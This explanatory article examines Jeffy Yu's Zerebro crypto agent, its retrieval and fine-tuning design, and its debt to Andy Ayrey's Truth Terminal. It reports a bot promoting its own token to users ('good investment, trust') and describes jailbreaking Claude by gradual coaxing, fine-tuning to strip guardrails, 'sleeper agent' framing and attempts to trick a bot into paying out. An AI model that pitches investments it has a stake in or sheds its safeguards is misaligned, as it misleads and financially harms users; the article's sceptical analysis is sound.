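# Jeffy Yu's Zerebro agent: its design and its debt to Truth Terminal

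## What were Truth Terminal and Zerebro?

Zerebro was an agent, a program in which a language model's output triggers actions such as publishing a post or making a payment. Jeffy Yu launched it in October 2024. It posted on social media, made art and music, and shared its name with a cryptocurrency token. About two weeks earlier, another agent, Truth Terminal, had become famous for its part in the rise of a joke token, GOAT. Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, had been running Truth Terminal on X since June of that year. Yu cited Truth Terminal in the paper that described Zerebro.

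### The Infinite Backrooms

Truth Terminal grew out of automated conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus. Ayrey began talking at length with the model in early 2024, when Anthropic had just released it. Blake Dodge of *Pirate Wires* (2025), who interviewed Ayrey, describes a patient sort of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop the manner its makers trained into it. Ayrey would bring up consciousness, or disappearing into the void, and coax the model a little further with each message. Then, to free up his evenings, he set two copies talking to each other, prompting one to dwell on self-awareness and the other to behave like a computer. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, he also told them that they were in a safe environment, gave them the keystroke Ctrl+C as a safeword and promised to step in if things got dangerous, though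 he never did.

Ayrey put the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms. According to Know Your Meme, he posted the link on 19 March 2024. Dodge puts the total at 9,000 conversations. Ayrey said about a third of them drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas.

Accounts of the project often call these Claudes "modified", which has caused some confusion. The LessWrong reconstruction originally reported that Ayrey had fine-tuned Claude on text from the message board 4chan, but a correction on the same page states that he had only prompted it, partly with the help of other copies of Claude. Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A prompt is text that the model reads and continues. It doesn't change the weights, and its influence ends with the conversation.

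One of the 9,000 conversations turned to goatse, a photograph of a naked man stretching open his anus, which internet pranksters have been tricking people into seeing since 1999. The two Claudes composed a mock scripture about it, the "Goatse Gospels", in which gazing at the picture brings spiritual insight. Ayrey thought the idea was funny and suspiciously catchy. He and Claude 3 Opus co-wrote a paper on AI-generated religions. Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT with narrow hips*, an admiring account of the later token's origins, dates that paper to 20 April 2024.

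### The model and its training text

Ayrey made Truth Terminal by fine-tuning Llama 70B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download and alter. He trained it on his own conversations with Claude Opus, according to *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024). Ayrey told Dodge that he had wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude forever, but that he got the code wrong. The program oversampled the moments when something he had typed made Claude refuse, so they became most of the training data. Dodge describes the result as a teenage Ayrey, fond of crude jokes and hungry for attention.

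The LessWrong reconstruction gives a different account, in which the training text is about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper on AI religions, and the base model is Llama 3.1. That version number cannot be right for the original bot, because Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 and the same page links to a Truth Terminal post of 17 June. The 500 may also be garbled, since Ayrey spoke of "maybe 500 megabytes" of text in an interview with Zarinah Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Ayrey's version deserves more trust because it is first-hand, but 500 megabytes of plain text is roughly 80 million words, far more than one person could exchange with a chatbot in a few months. Either the figure is loose or the file held a lot of repeated or automatically generated conversation. On both accounts, the training text probably included goatse,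 since requests for goatse memes were among the things Claude had refused Ayrey.

### How posts reached X

The model worked at a simulated command line, a screen for typing instructions to a computer. To post to X, it wrote a command followed by a sentence in quotation marks, and the surrounding software published the sentence. The LessWrong reconstruction reproduces some of the on-screen text, including a warning to the model, in capitals, that it sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter.

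The model also saw a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and direct messages. Lazar, passing on Ayrey's description, writes that it could post anything, except that Ayrey filtered out racism, but not sexual content, and chose which posts it replied to.

Ayrey's remarks to Agnew suggest that he had more influence over the posts. "I select branches on this", he said, and described finding the salient parts and navigating towards novelty. A language model given the same text several times will usually continue it in different ways. Someone who repeatedly picks the best continuation and lets the model carry on from there strongly influences the result, even if the model wrote every word. Ayrey did not tell Agnew how many of the published posts he had steered in this way, so the share remains unknown.

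Marlon Ettinger's sceptical Daily Dot article, *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…* (2024), gives other evidence on Ayrey's supervision. Ayrey held the log-in for the X account but said that he did not post from it and had deleted only two posts, both of them the goatse image. Two deletions in four months is weak evidence of light supervision, because a person who chooses among drafts has little to delete afterwards. Ayrey also said that he was monitoring the bot in real time. He later built a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters, and he told Dodge that there was material he did not let it tweet.

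### The grant and the GOAT token

For its first three weeks on X, Truth Terminal posted musings and jokes with no mention of goatse. The LessWrong reconstruction dates the first mention to 8 July, in reply to a user whose question contained the phrase "deep shitposts". From then on the account returned to the subject constantly and said its purpose was to promote the "Goatse Singularity". The reconstruction treats the episode as an example of a "sleeper agent", a model with a dormant behaviour that a trigger switches on. A more ordinary explanation is that a model with goatse in its training text was likely to bring it up eventually, and a crude question made that more likely.

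Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, noticed the account at about this time. Truth Terminal had posted that it and Andreessen were discussing whether he would buy it and set it free. Andreessen asked whether a grant would do instead. According to Ettinger, Truth Terminal replied with a list of expenses: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth just over $50,000, to a wallet that the LessWrong reconstruction identifies as Ayrey's. Ettinger could not establish whether the bot had any connection to the wallet, but found that whoever controlled the wallet had moved most of the bitcoin through a series of other wallets.

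In *Truth Terminal*, the introduction to an episode of their podcast, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the bot autonomous and write that the funding sparked its ambition to launch a token. In the LessWrong chronology, however, the bot had already listed a cryptocurrency among its plans before Andreessen made the offer. The idea came up again over the summer. Truth Terminal once posted about launching its own token, TRUTH, and Lazar notes that Ayrey signalled a similar intention in August.

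Someone other than Truth Terminal created GOAT, a memecoin. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens whose price depends mainly on attention and shared jokes; Dogecoin is the best-known example. Making one takes very little skill, and by 2024 many automated accounts on X were looking for popular memes and promoting new tokens named after them. According to the LessWrong reconstruction, Truth Terminal posted at 10:11 p.m. on 10 October about an imaginary species, Goatseus Maximus, which it said it would keep writing about until the creature came into existence. At 11:17 a cryptocurrency enthusiast pointed the account to GOAT, a newly created token named after the species. At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy any, and twelve minutes later it endorsed the token.

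Lazar writes that nobody knows who created GOAT, and Horowitz and Andreessen attribute it to an anonymous developer. So a person made the token, while the bot contributed the name, the joke and an audience. The bot endorsed the token in answer to a direct question from its operator, and that endorsement sent buyers towards it.

Holders of GOAT then sent tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet as gifts, hoping for more publicity. The wallet eventually held about 1.93 million GOAT, which was worth a million dollars when the price reached $0.52, and headlines about the first AI millionaire followed. GOAT's total market value peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Dodge. On 25 October, Lazar valued the tokens that Ayrey reported holding at over $800,000.

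Ettinger quotes sceptics who objected that Truth Terminal had planned nothing and traded nothing, and they were right about the money. Its output triggered posts, after any selection by Ayrey, but a human handled the payments. Many people tried to trick the bot into transferring funds to them, which Lazar calls pointless because it could act only through Ayrey.

### Yu and Zerebro

GOAT's success set off a rush of imitators. blocmates' *Zerebro Founder EXCLUSIVE* (2024), a podcast interview with Yu from 7 December, places Zerebro's token among the agent tokens that followed on the Solana and Base blockchains. By then, Zerebro's token was among the largest that had started on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token on Solana.

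Yu founded the project with Agustín Cortes, who goes by "Tint". CoinDesk's *Zerebro*, a price page with a short description, names only Yu "and associated collaborators" and attributes the system to Yu "and the OpenAI ecosystem". This looks like a misreading of the title page of *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, 2024), which gives Yu's affiliation as Parallel Polis and lists a second author, "GPT-o1", with OpenAI as its institution. Ayrey had already credited a language model as co-author in April. The GPT-o1 credit doesn't show that OpenAI contributed to Zerebro beyond supplying models that Yu used.

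CoinDesk gives 25 October 2024 as the token's launch date, fifteen days after GOAT appeared. Yu's paper lists 29 October as the date of both its receipt and its publication, which left no time for outside review. Because the token launched before the paper, Yu could already report how it had performed. Neither date shows when Zerebro itself began to post.

The paper's subtitle refers to "on-chain autonomy through hyperstition". A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true because people believe it and act on it. The word comes from the circle that formed around the British philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s. Yu credits Land alone and places the word's origin in speculative realism, but that philosophical movement only got its name in 2007, years after Land's circle had started using the word.

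Goatseus Maximus shows why the idea appeals to people who build agents. An account announced an imaginary animal and promised to write it into being, and about an hour later a memecoin with that name was on sale. GOAT fits the idea less closely than it seems to, because buyers didn't have to believe in the animal or in the Goatse Gospels. As with any memecoin, they only had to expect that others would buy it too. Yu's definition is broad enough to cover both belief in the story and expectation of other buyers, since it requires only that a fictional story become reality through "viral spread and acceptance". Yu cited GOAT as a demonstration that AI-generated narratives can have real economic effects.

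According to Yu, Zerebro combined a model fine-tuned on "schizophrenic" text with a searchable memory of past conversations, and it had created its own token. Yu says it posted on Twitter, the messaging service Telegram, and Warpcast, an app for the social network Farcaster. CoinDesk lists the same three platforms, but its wording is too close to the paper's to count as independent support. Yu also reported that Zerebro made pictures and registered them on another blockchain, Polygon, as non-fungible tokens, which are blockchain records of who owns a digital item. By the time of the blocmates interview in December, the project had expanded into music collaborations, and Yu was promoting ZerePy, an open-source framework that other people could use to build their own agents.

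## How did Yu say Zerebro worked?

Most of what outsiders know about Zerebro's design comes from *Memes, Markets, and Machines*, Yu's October 2024 paper. Yu's team did not publish Zerebro's code, so nobody else could check the description against it. Promoters accepted the description anyway. Alea Research's *Hyperstition*, an investment case for the token, credits the paper with "scientific rigor" and repeats its technical claims as fact.

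The paper's closing disclaimer is a reason for more caution. Yu writes that GPT-based tools helped with the writing, and that the sources were still "undergoing active revision" for accuracy, completeness and attribution. He also holds "the authors" responsible for all the ideas, although one of the two is GPT-o1.

At least two of the fifteen references have wrong titles. Yu lists a study in *Nature* as "Model collapse in generative models", but it is actually titled "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data". The entry for a psychology study has a garbled title and the wrong last page. Both entries have the correct DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, so readers can still find the articles. References written by language models often combine a correct identifier with a plausible but false title.

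### From a message to a post

Suppose someone on X asks Zerebro about the moon. In the system Yu describes, the software first uses an OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, to turn the question into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then searches Pinecone, a commercial database for embeddings, where it has stored earlier conversations.

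The search depends on a measure of how alike two embeddings are. In the sample code in Pinecone's *text-embedding-ada-002*, a page about using this model, the measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds up the results. The bottom line treats the lists as arrows in space and divides by the arrows' lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. A search about the moon might therefore find an old joke about tides that never mentioned the moon.

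The software adds the best matches and the new question to the prompt, and a language model drafts a reply. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Yu gives GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, as an example, but the live account may have used a different one. The draft then goes through a sentiment check, which estimates whether its tone is positive or negative. This check cannot detect false claims. The software then publishes the reply and stores the exchange in Pinecone, where later searches can find it.

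Many developers were building chatbots this way in 2024. Yu's paper calls one of Zerebro's core modules "GPT Wrapper", a term for a thin layer of software around one of OpenAI's models. Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, nevertheless introduced its January 2025 interview with Yu and Cortes by saying that Zerebro "transcends mere GPT wrappers".

The memory was also less complete in October 2024 than later descriptions suggest. Yu listed more accurate retrieval and a shared memory across Telegram, X and Warpcast as future work, so a conversation on Telegram presumably could not yet inform a post on X. Alea Research, writing soon after ZerePy came out, described the shared memory as a working feature. Yu's team may have built it by then, but Alea Research offers no evidence of this.

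### An index of the wrong size

The sample code in Yu's paper sets up the Pinecone memory by creating an index, the structure that holds the embeddings, with room for 768 numbers per embedding. But text-embedding-ada-002 produces embeddings of 1,536 numbers, according to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*, and Pinecone's own sample code sets the index to that size.

Pinecone rejects embeddings whose size differs from the index's. In 2023 a user, sjai, in *Vector dimension does not match the dimension of the index*, reported an error when trying to store 1,536 numbers per entry in an index made for 8. The answer on Pinecone's forum was that the two sizes must match and that an index's size can't be changed after it is created. OpenAI lets developers shorten embeddings, but it introduced that option with the models that followed text-embedding-ada-002.

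As printed, Yu's code would fail when it tried to save its first memory. The live system may not have had this fault, because changing one number before creating the index would fix it. BERT, an older Google model, and many models based on it use embeddings of length 768, so Yu or GPT-o1 may have copied that number from code written for one of them. The printed code is an illustration that nobody had run with the embedding model Yu names, so it is poor evidence of how Zerebro worked.

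### The "schizophrenic" fine-tuning

Yu attributes Zerebro's odd style mainly to fine-tuning on "schizophrenic" responses, meaning erratic, loosely associative text. The method was supervised fine-tuning, in which each training example pairs a request with the answer that the model should learn to give. The model assigns a probability to each successive word, or piece of a word, in that answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

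loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | request, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the piece of text at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it, given the request and the preceding text of the answer. The loss is large when the model assigned the answer a low probability. After training on enough strange answers, the model becomes likely to produce strange continuations.

A public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows what such pairs can look like. It is designed for imitating cryptocurrency bots on Twitter, including Truth Terminal, and formatted for OpenAI's GPT-4o models. Each Truth Terminal record contains a standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, followed by a request for a tweet in the bot's style and a tweet that serves as the right answer. One answer is "the tape loops and the loom weaves", and another is "okay". Because the request is the same in every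 record, a model trained on them would learn the bot's voice but very little about answering particular questions. Nothing connects this dataset to Zerebro, and Yu's own examples may have looked different.

Yu's design uses fine-tuning for the style and the Pinecone memory for what people had said. This division matches advice that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on a page of his blog, *14 items tagged "fine-tuning"*. The advice is that fine-tuning suits specialised tasks and styles better than factual recall, while adding text to the prompt is like letting the model take an exam with open notes.

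Yu's account of the training text is inconsistent, even within the paper. In the abstract, Yu mentions "schizophrenic" responses and conversations scraped from Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms, but in the conclusion he mentions only integrating the "concept" of the Backrooms. A sponsored article on Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site, gives a much longer list: Truth Terminal conversations, "schizophrenic response data", Gen Z slang, posts from Reddit, 4chan and Twitter, and material from cryptocurrency influencers. Yu's team may have trained a new model on more text after October, or the list may be sales copy. Blockworks says below the article that it has not verified the content.

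Neither account gives the size of the dataset or the source of the "schizophrenic" responses. They could be posts by people with a diagnosis, imitations by people without one, or text Yu generated with another model. If patients wrote them, it is unclear whether they agreed to this use. If the responses are imitations, the model learned a popular idea of schizophrenia.

Yu also reports no comparison with an untuned model. Yu could have given the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning and had readers judge the posts without knowing which version wrote them. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of Zerebro's strangeness came from the training. Prompts alone can produce strange text, as they did when Ayrey's two Claudes composed the Goatse Gospels without fine-tuning. Developers can also raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes it choose unlikely words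 more often.

### Schizotypy and creativity

Yu cites the psychology study with the garbled title as scientific support for linking this kind of text with creativity. The study, *Verbal creativity and schizotypal personality in relation to prefrontal hemispheric laterality* (Folley and Park, 2005), compared patients with schizophrenia, healthy controls and people with schizotypal personalities. Schizotypy is a set of traits, such as unusual perceptions and loose associations, that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia and also occur in people who are not ill. Participants had to think of uses for ordinary and ambiguous objects, a standard test of divergent thinking, or the ability to come up with many different ideas.

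The schizotypal group did best. The patients with schizophrenia scored about the same as the healthy controls, so the study doesn't support the idea that schizophrenia itself gives a creative advantage. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Divergent Thinking in Patients with Schizophrenia*, Nemoto, Mizuno and Kashima (2006) tested 26 patients and 26 controls and found that the patients did worse than the controls, particularly with ideas that required originality or a change of viewpoint.

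The evidence is mixed even for schizotypy. *Insomnia and intellect mask the positive link between schizotypal traits and creativity* (2018) reports no significant association with verbal divergent thinking, but notes that its sample may have been too small to detect a weak one. In *Schizotypy and Creativity*, Koivisto and Toivanen tested 213 people aged 18 to 78. They linked more original answers to one trait, impulsive nonconformity, but described the overall relationship as unclear.

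A larger gap between these studies and Zerebro is that all of them measured people. A person has to understand an object to think of an unusual use for it. A language model trained on disjointed text learns to produce disjointed text, but Yu did not test whether its ideas improve.

### The memory and model collapse

Yu claims that Zerebro's memory prevented model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained repeatedly on text that models generated. In the *Nature* study that Yu cites, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare material disappeared first, because each model seldom reproduced it and so left the next with even fewer examples to learn from. Yu argues that people's messages are varied and unpredictable, and that a constant supply of them kept Zerebro's output varied too.

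The argument confuses training with retrieval. Collapse happens to a model's weights over several rounds of training, whereas searching the Pinecone memory only adds text to a prompt. A model that nobody retrains cannot collapse in this sense, with or without a memory. If Yu had later retrained Zerebro on the stored conversations, the human messages might have helped prevent collapse, but Zerebro's own messages, which were also stored, are the sort of text that causes it.

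The Backrooms scrapes used to train Zerebro were model-generated text, written by two Claudes. One round of such training is far from the repeated cycle in the *Nature* study, and there is no sign that it damaged Zerebro. Still, this training was the part of the design where collapse was a relevant worry, and the memory did not affect it.

A memory can even make a bot more repetitive. The search returns passages that resemble the current conversation, including the bot's own earlier lines, and a language model readily copies patterns in its prompt. If the bot repeats an old joke, the software stores the new version too, which makes the joke easier to find next time. New messages from people would work against this, as Yu supposed. Yu reports no count of how often Zerebro reused its own phrases from week to week, which would have shown which effect was stronger.

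### Four experiments without measurements

Yu's paper describes four experiments and reports that all of them succeeded, but gives no measurements. In one, Zerebro posted automatically on its three platforms while the system monitored likes, shares and comments. Yu reports "high engagement rates" but gives no rate, no period and no other account for comparison. Yu also counts this experiment as evidence that the memory prevented collapse.

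For the art experiment, Yu planned to assess the pictures' uniqueness and appeal and to apply "diversity metrics". In the results section, Yu reports that diversity and creativity were high but does not name the metrics or the judges.

In the last experiment, Zerebro was to sell its pictures as non-fungible tokens on Polygon. Yu writes that it sold "numerous" tokens but gives no number, price or buyer, although anyone can look up such sales on Polygon's public ledger. Alea Research dates Zerebro's move into non-fungible tokens to November, after the date on the paper. Alea Research may have been imprecise, Yu may have added the result in a later revision, or Yu may have reported a plan as an accomplishment.

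The only performance figure in the abstract is the token's market value of $3 million. It shows that traders were interested in the token, but it has no bearing on whether the posts were varied, the pictures were good or the memory worked.

### Looser models and identity checks

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and answer cautiously, which Yu thought made them less original. Yu also thought that jailbreaking, usually seen as a security problem, could serve creative work. Fine-tuning on "schizophrenic" text was meant to give Zerebro the looseness of a jailbroken model permanently, without special prompts. The Blockworks article calls this "freebasing" and claims it unlocks abilities that companies' guardrails had suppressed.

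A model trained to be polite and careful plausibly writes duller jokes. Fine-tuning adds more training on top of the company's, which may weaken the model's tendency to refuse but will also change other things, so it cannot simply remove the restrictions and expose an original model underneath. Strange posts aren't evidence of suppressed abilities either, because training on strange text would produce them anyway.

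The other changes can be hard to foresee. Willison (2025) described research in which a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect required both models to have the same base, so it would not have carried Claude's hidden preferences into GPT-4o-mini. But it shows that training text can change a model in ways unrelated to the text's subject, and that reading the text beforehand may not reveal those changes.

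In the paper, Yu calls for higher barriers to access and for "Know Your Customer" checks, the identity checks that banks carry out on new clients, so that only vetted people could use jailbroken models. Yu doesn't explain who would do the vetting or what would disqualify an applicant. Such checks are feasible when a company runs the model on its own computers and can turn users away, but they do little once people can download the weights.

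The Blockworks article presents Zerebro's creativity as a step towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in every area, and says that such AI is near. But in late 2025, Yu argued in an AI-written manifesto that AI would not reach human level.

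## What did Yu take from Truth Terminal, and what did Yu change?

Yu names Truth Terminal in only one passage of the Zerebro paper. There, Yu mentions Zerebro's "connection to the Truth Terminal project" without explaining it, and gives GOAT as an example of the influence such a bot can have. Nothing else in the paper suggests that Yu worked with Ayrey, though the phrase could be read that way.

Two of the fifteen references in Yu's paper are to Ayrey's work. One is the Infinite Backrooms website, and the other is *When AIs Play God(se)*, a paper on AI-generated religions that Ayrey wrote with Claude 3 Opus. Yu cites Ayrey's paper for the claim that GOAT had real economic effects. If that paper dates from April 2024, as Delphi Digital says, it cannot support the claim, because GOAT did not exist until October.

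The interviews add no direct statement from Yu on this. The introduction to blocmates' December 2024 interview connects Zerebro with Truth Terminal and GOAT, but in the interviewer's words. Bankless interviewed Yu and Cortes for more than an hour in January 2025, but its published summary doesn't mention Truth Terminal and describes Zerebro as "conceived by Jeffy and Tint".

The most specific account of the inspiration comes from a promoter, Alea Research, and is about Cortes. It says he and Yu met in 2021 at an educational blockchain start-up, where Yu was an engineering intern. After the start-up closed in 2022, Cortes worked for several blockchain projects and Yu turned to AI. The launch of Truth Terminal convinced Cortes that the idea had potential, and he got back in touch with Yu. Alea Research names no source, though the biographical detail suggests that it spoke to one of the founders.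 It is also unclear whether "launch" means June 2024, when Truth Terminal joined X, or October, when it became famous. If Cortes noticed it in October, the founders had about two weeks to go from the idea to a token.

### The training text and the self-dialogues

Yu writes in the introduction that Zerebro learned from "scraped conversations of the infinite backrooms" and credits Ayrey's site. The sponsored Blockworks article lists "Truth Terminal conversations" instead, which may refer to the same material. Alea Research writes of "Truth Terminal's Infinite Backrooms", but the archive consists of conversations between copies of Claude, and Ayrey started it before he made Truth Terminal. Yu doesn't say whether he asked Ayrey for permission.

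Yu also borrowed the self-dialogue and its name, "Infinite Backrooms". In the "Infinite Backrooms experiment" on zerebro.org, Zerebro held conversations with itself. The software stored each conversation in the Pinecone memory so that later ones could draw on it. Yu planned to assess whether the text stayed varied and coherent and whether rare material survived over many rounds. According to the paper, Zerebro met these criteria.

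Ayrey had two copies of Claude talk to each other and published the transcripts for people to read. Yu changed this format by having the software feed the conversations back into the bot's own memory. The change fits poorly with Yu's argument that messages from people kept Zerebro's output varied, because no people took part in these conversations. Yu still credits the result partly to "the inherent entropy of human interactions". The searches may have brought up older messages from people, which would partly support the argument, but Yu doesn't report how often that happened.

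Elsewhere, the paper describes the infinite backrooms as "a metaphor for endless, labyrinthine spaces". That fits the Backrooms, an older internet horror story about a maze of empty rooms, better than it fits an archive of chatbot transcripts. The meaning had drifted further by mid-December, when 421's *What Shall We Do Tonight, Zerebro?*, an enthusiastic article about agents and their tokens, explained the phrase as a metaphor for the supposedly infinite scope of Zerebro's databases. The article doesn't mention Ayrey, whose project the name came from.

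### The persona

Both bots posted about not knowing what they were. In *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Ayrey told Walker (2025) that Truth Terminal claims to be sentient but has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself. On 26 October 2024, three days before the date on Yu's paper, Zerebro's account announced that it had been "reawakened" and was "still learning what i am". A Blockworks reporter who tried several crypto chatbots for *Crypto AI agents are mostly old tech in new packaging* found that Zerebro had "the same edgy existential vibes as its predecessor truth_terminal".

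Truth Terminal preached about goatse, while Zerebro, according to 421, presented itself as a "schizo artist" who shared pictures, music and jokes, some of them self-congratulatory. Zerebro was friendlier and more talkative on Telegram.

Yu probably borrowed something from Truth Terminal, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish deliberate imitation. A model trained on the two Claudes' conversations would tend to write about its own nature whatever its developer intended, because Ayrey had prompted one of them to dwell on self-awareness. If Yu's team also trained Zerebro on Truth Terminal's posts, which is one way to read the promoters' lists, the likeness was probably deliberate. The artist persona has no obvious counterpart in Truth Terminal and looks like Yu's own idea.

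### The AI co-author and hyperstition

Yu probably got the idea of crediting a model as co-author from Ayrey. Yu's reference list includes "Ayrey, A. R., & Opus, C.", so he knew of the precedent when he put GPT-o1 on his own title page. The practice predates Ayrey, since a few researchers had listed ChatGPT as an author as early as 2022. The credit made more sense in Ayrey's case because his paper was about a religion that copies of Claude had made up, so Claude was helping to write about its own output. Yu's paper gives GPT-4o-mini as an example of the model behind Zerebro and doesn't describe GPT-o1 as having any part in the bot.

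Yu took the example of GOAT from Truth Terminal, but the word "hyperstition" is only a resemblance between the two projects. Yu credits the word to Nick Land, and a writer could connect it with GOAT without Ayrey's help. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, a scholarly paper from November 2024, calls GOAT's rise "a vivid illustration of the power of hyperstition" and doesn't rely on Yu for the point.

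Ayrey and Yu also wanted different things from the idea. Ayrey told Agnew that people should fill the data used to train future models with varied, hopeful text, in order to "hyperstition the best version of the future". He described GOAT as a study in "memetic contagion" and in the risks of letting language models generate ideas without supervision. Yu's paper treats such contagion as a sales method, an approach Alea Research summarised in the section heading "Hyperstition is the Business Model". The paper reports that Zerebro promoted its token with "strategically crafted memes" that exploited herd behaviour, and that tying the token to popular stories "ensured that the token was perceived as a valuable and trustworthy asset".

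### The token

The projects differ most clearly in who owned the token. An anonymous outsider made GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it afterwards. Yu presented Zerebro's token as the agent's own creation, made using a wallet that Yu's side had funded with a little SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. Whether or not the agent created it, the token belonged to the project from the start.

Ayrey could therefore keep some distance from GOAT. IQ.wiki quotes him calling it "a community meme generated around my work". On 21 October he said that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it gifts, and had traded none. He wrote that he hoped to benefit from the token, but that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. This is his own account, and he still stood to gain a great deal. *Pirate Wires* was "pretty sure" he had become a millionaire.

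Yu, by contrast, was closely involved with Zerebro's token. The October paper announces plans for financial products built around it, including "yield farming", in which holders lend or lock up tokens in return for a payout. Alea Research describes a later scheme called "listen to burn", under which income from Zerebro's music would pay for buying back tokens and destroying them. Reducing the supply is supposed to raise the price of the remaining tokens. The Blockworks reporter also saw the bot promote the token in a public Telegram chat, where it wrote "$ZEREBRO good investment, trust".

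Truth Terminal and Ayrey had both raised the idea of an agent with its own token over the summer, before Yu's project launched one. Yu's paper reports that the token soon reached a market value of $13 million. Alea Research later reported a peak of almost $700 million.

### Art, music and a framework for others

Besides the memory, Yu added art and music, which Truth Terminal did not have. The art for sale consisted of 299 non-fungible tokens on Polygon, according to 421. A mixtape, *Genesis*, had more than 20,000 streams on Spotify, according to the sponsored Blockworks article, and a three-song EP followed in December. The reporter who found most crypto agents contrived made a partial exception for Zerebro's rap album, calling it "actually kind of good".

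ZerePy, the open-source framework, let other people run agents on X using models from OpenAI or Anthropic. When Yu's team released it, its agents could post, reply, repost and read their timelines, and the team planned to add memory later. Bankless also describes Zentients, a planned website where people with no programming skills could build an agent in a few clicks.

Alea Research says Yu's team also planned a paid service that would let businesses run models fine-tuned to have particular personalities, "such as Truth Terminal". If that is accurate, the team meant to sell the style of Ayrey's bot as a product. Alea Research doesn't say whether Ayrey was involved.

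### A reusable system or a copy made to sell a token

On a sympathetic reading, Yu turned an art experiment into a system that others could use. Truth Terminal depended heavily on Ayrey, who selected branches of its text and chose which posts it answered, and nobody could reproduce his taste by following instructions. Yu described an agent as a set of separate parts, such as a memory, a posting module and an image generator, and his team later published a framework for building more agents. Yu also credited Ayrey in the paper, which suggests he wasn't trying to pass off the idea as his own.

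The contents of the ZerePy framework weaken this reading. Yu's paper attributes Zerebro's character to the "schizophrenic" fine-tuning and the memory. The first version of ZerePy had no memory, and its users worked with models from OpenAI or Anthropic, not Zerebro's own. It mostly gave them code for posting on X, which was useful but had little to do with what supposedly made Zerebro special.

On a less generous view, Yu copied Truth Terminal's style and its effect on the market to sell a token. The timing fits this view, since Zerebro's token appeared fifteen days after GOAT. So does the pattern the Blockworks reporter noticed, in which projects attached tokens to familiar technology. On New Year's Eve, the investor Haseeb Qureshi similarly complained that most so-called agents were chatbots with memecoins attached and did little on their own besides posting on Twitter, as Jakobson reported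 in *AI Memecoin Craze Will End in a Year*. However, Qureshi was describing the whole field, so his complaint is weak evidence about any one project.

The amount of work Yu did afterward is also hard to explain if Yu copied Truth Terminal only for a quick sale, since many memecoin creators stop after the first week. But the music and the framework gave people new reasons to buy the token, so the extra work doesn't rule out a commercial motive. Alea Research recommended the token, arguing that anyone can copy a framework but not a brand.

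The paper came out four days after the token. It ends with five plans, two for the bot's memory and three for blockchain finance and expansion to more blockchains. None of them involves music or a framework for other developers. When blocmates advertised a "huge alpha leak" (inside information) about ZerePy on 7 December, the token had been trading for six weeks. The idea of a reusable system therefore fits what Yu's team did after the token succeeded, but the launch itself looks much more like an attempt to repeat GOAT's success with a token that the project owned.

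### Ayrey's response

Ayrey is not known to have commented publicly on Zerebro or Yu. blocmates' *Truth Terminal Creator Andy Ayrey on GOAT, AI Agents & Meme Coins* (2024), an interview released on the date printed on Yu's paper, lists who made GOAT among its topics, but not Zerebro. Zerebro doesn't come up in the interview with Agnew either.

Speaking about the market around his own bot, Ayrey told Agnew that it was strange to watch people find something new, turn it into a token and speculate on it. He said Truth Terminal talked like a teenage boy but reasoned like a toddler, and that many people were making money from the output of "basically" a baby.

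He also expected more such bots, and warned in a TechCrunch interview, summarised in a reworded repost, that ideas from AI systems could spread new ideologies through memecoins and social media algorithms. According to the repost, more bots with their own personalities will follow, some of them harmful because of the internet text that shaped them. Ayrey's next step was Upward Spiral, a venture with $500,000 in backing that studies how to make AI systems behave well when no single company controls them.

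## How much did Zerebro do without people?

Yu calls Zerebro autonomous throughout the October 2024 paper. The word covers several questions: who sets the goals, who writes the text, who chooses when to act, who holds the money and passwords, and who can stop the program. A program can run for weeks without anyone touching it even though its owner chose the schedule, pays to run it and can turn it off.

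Most claims about Zerebro's autonomy come from Yu. Protos' *Zerebro founder Jeffy Yu faked his suicide* reports that he staged his death in May 2025 and that a reporter then found him alive. This is one reason not to rely on his word alone.

### Posting

The best public evidence of how Zerebro may have posted is ZerePy, a framework that Yu announced on 19 November 2024 and released on 21 December. Blorm, the founders' software team, describes *ZerePy* in its instructions as "a modularized version of the Zerebro backend" with similar core functions, but nobody outside the team can check how similar the two were.

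To make an agent, a person fills in a file with a name, a biography, a list of traits and some sample posts. Blorm advises users to write a story for the agent and choose the samples carefully. The sample biography includes the line "You don't know how you got here". Zerebro's account similarly posted that it was still learning what it was. A bot can sound bewildered by its own existence because someone wrote that into its file, although Zerebro's training on the Backrooms conversations could have had the same effect.

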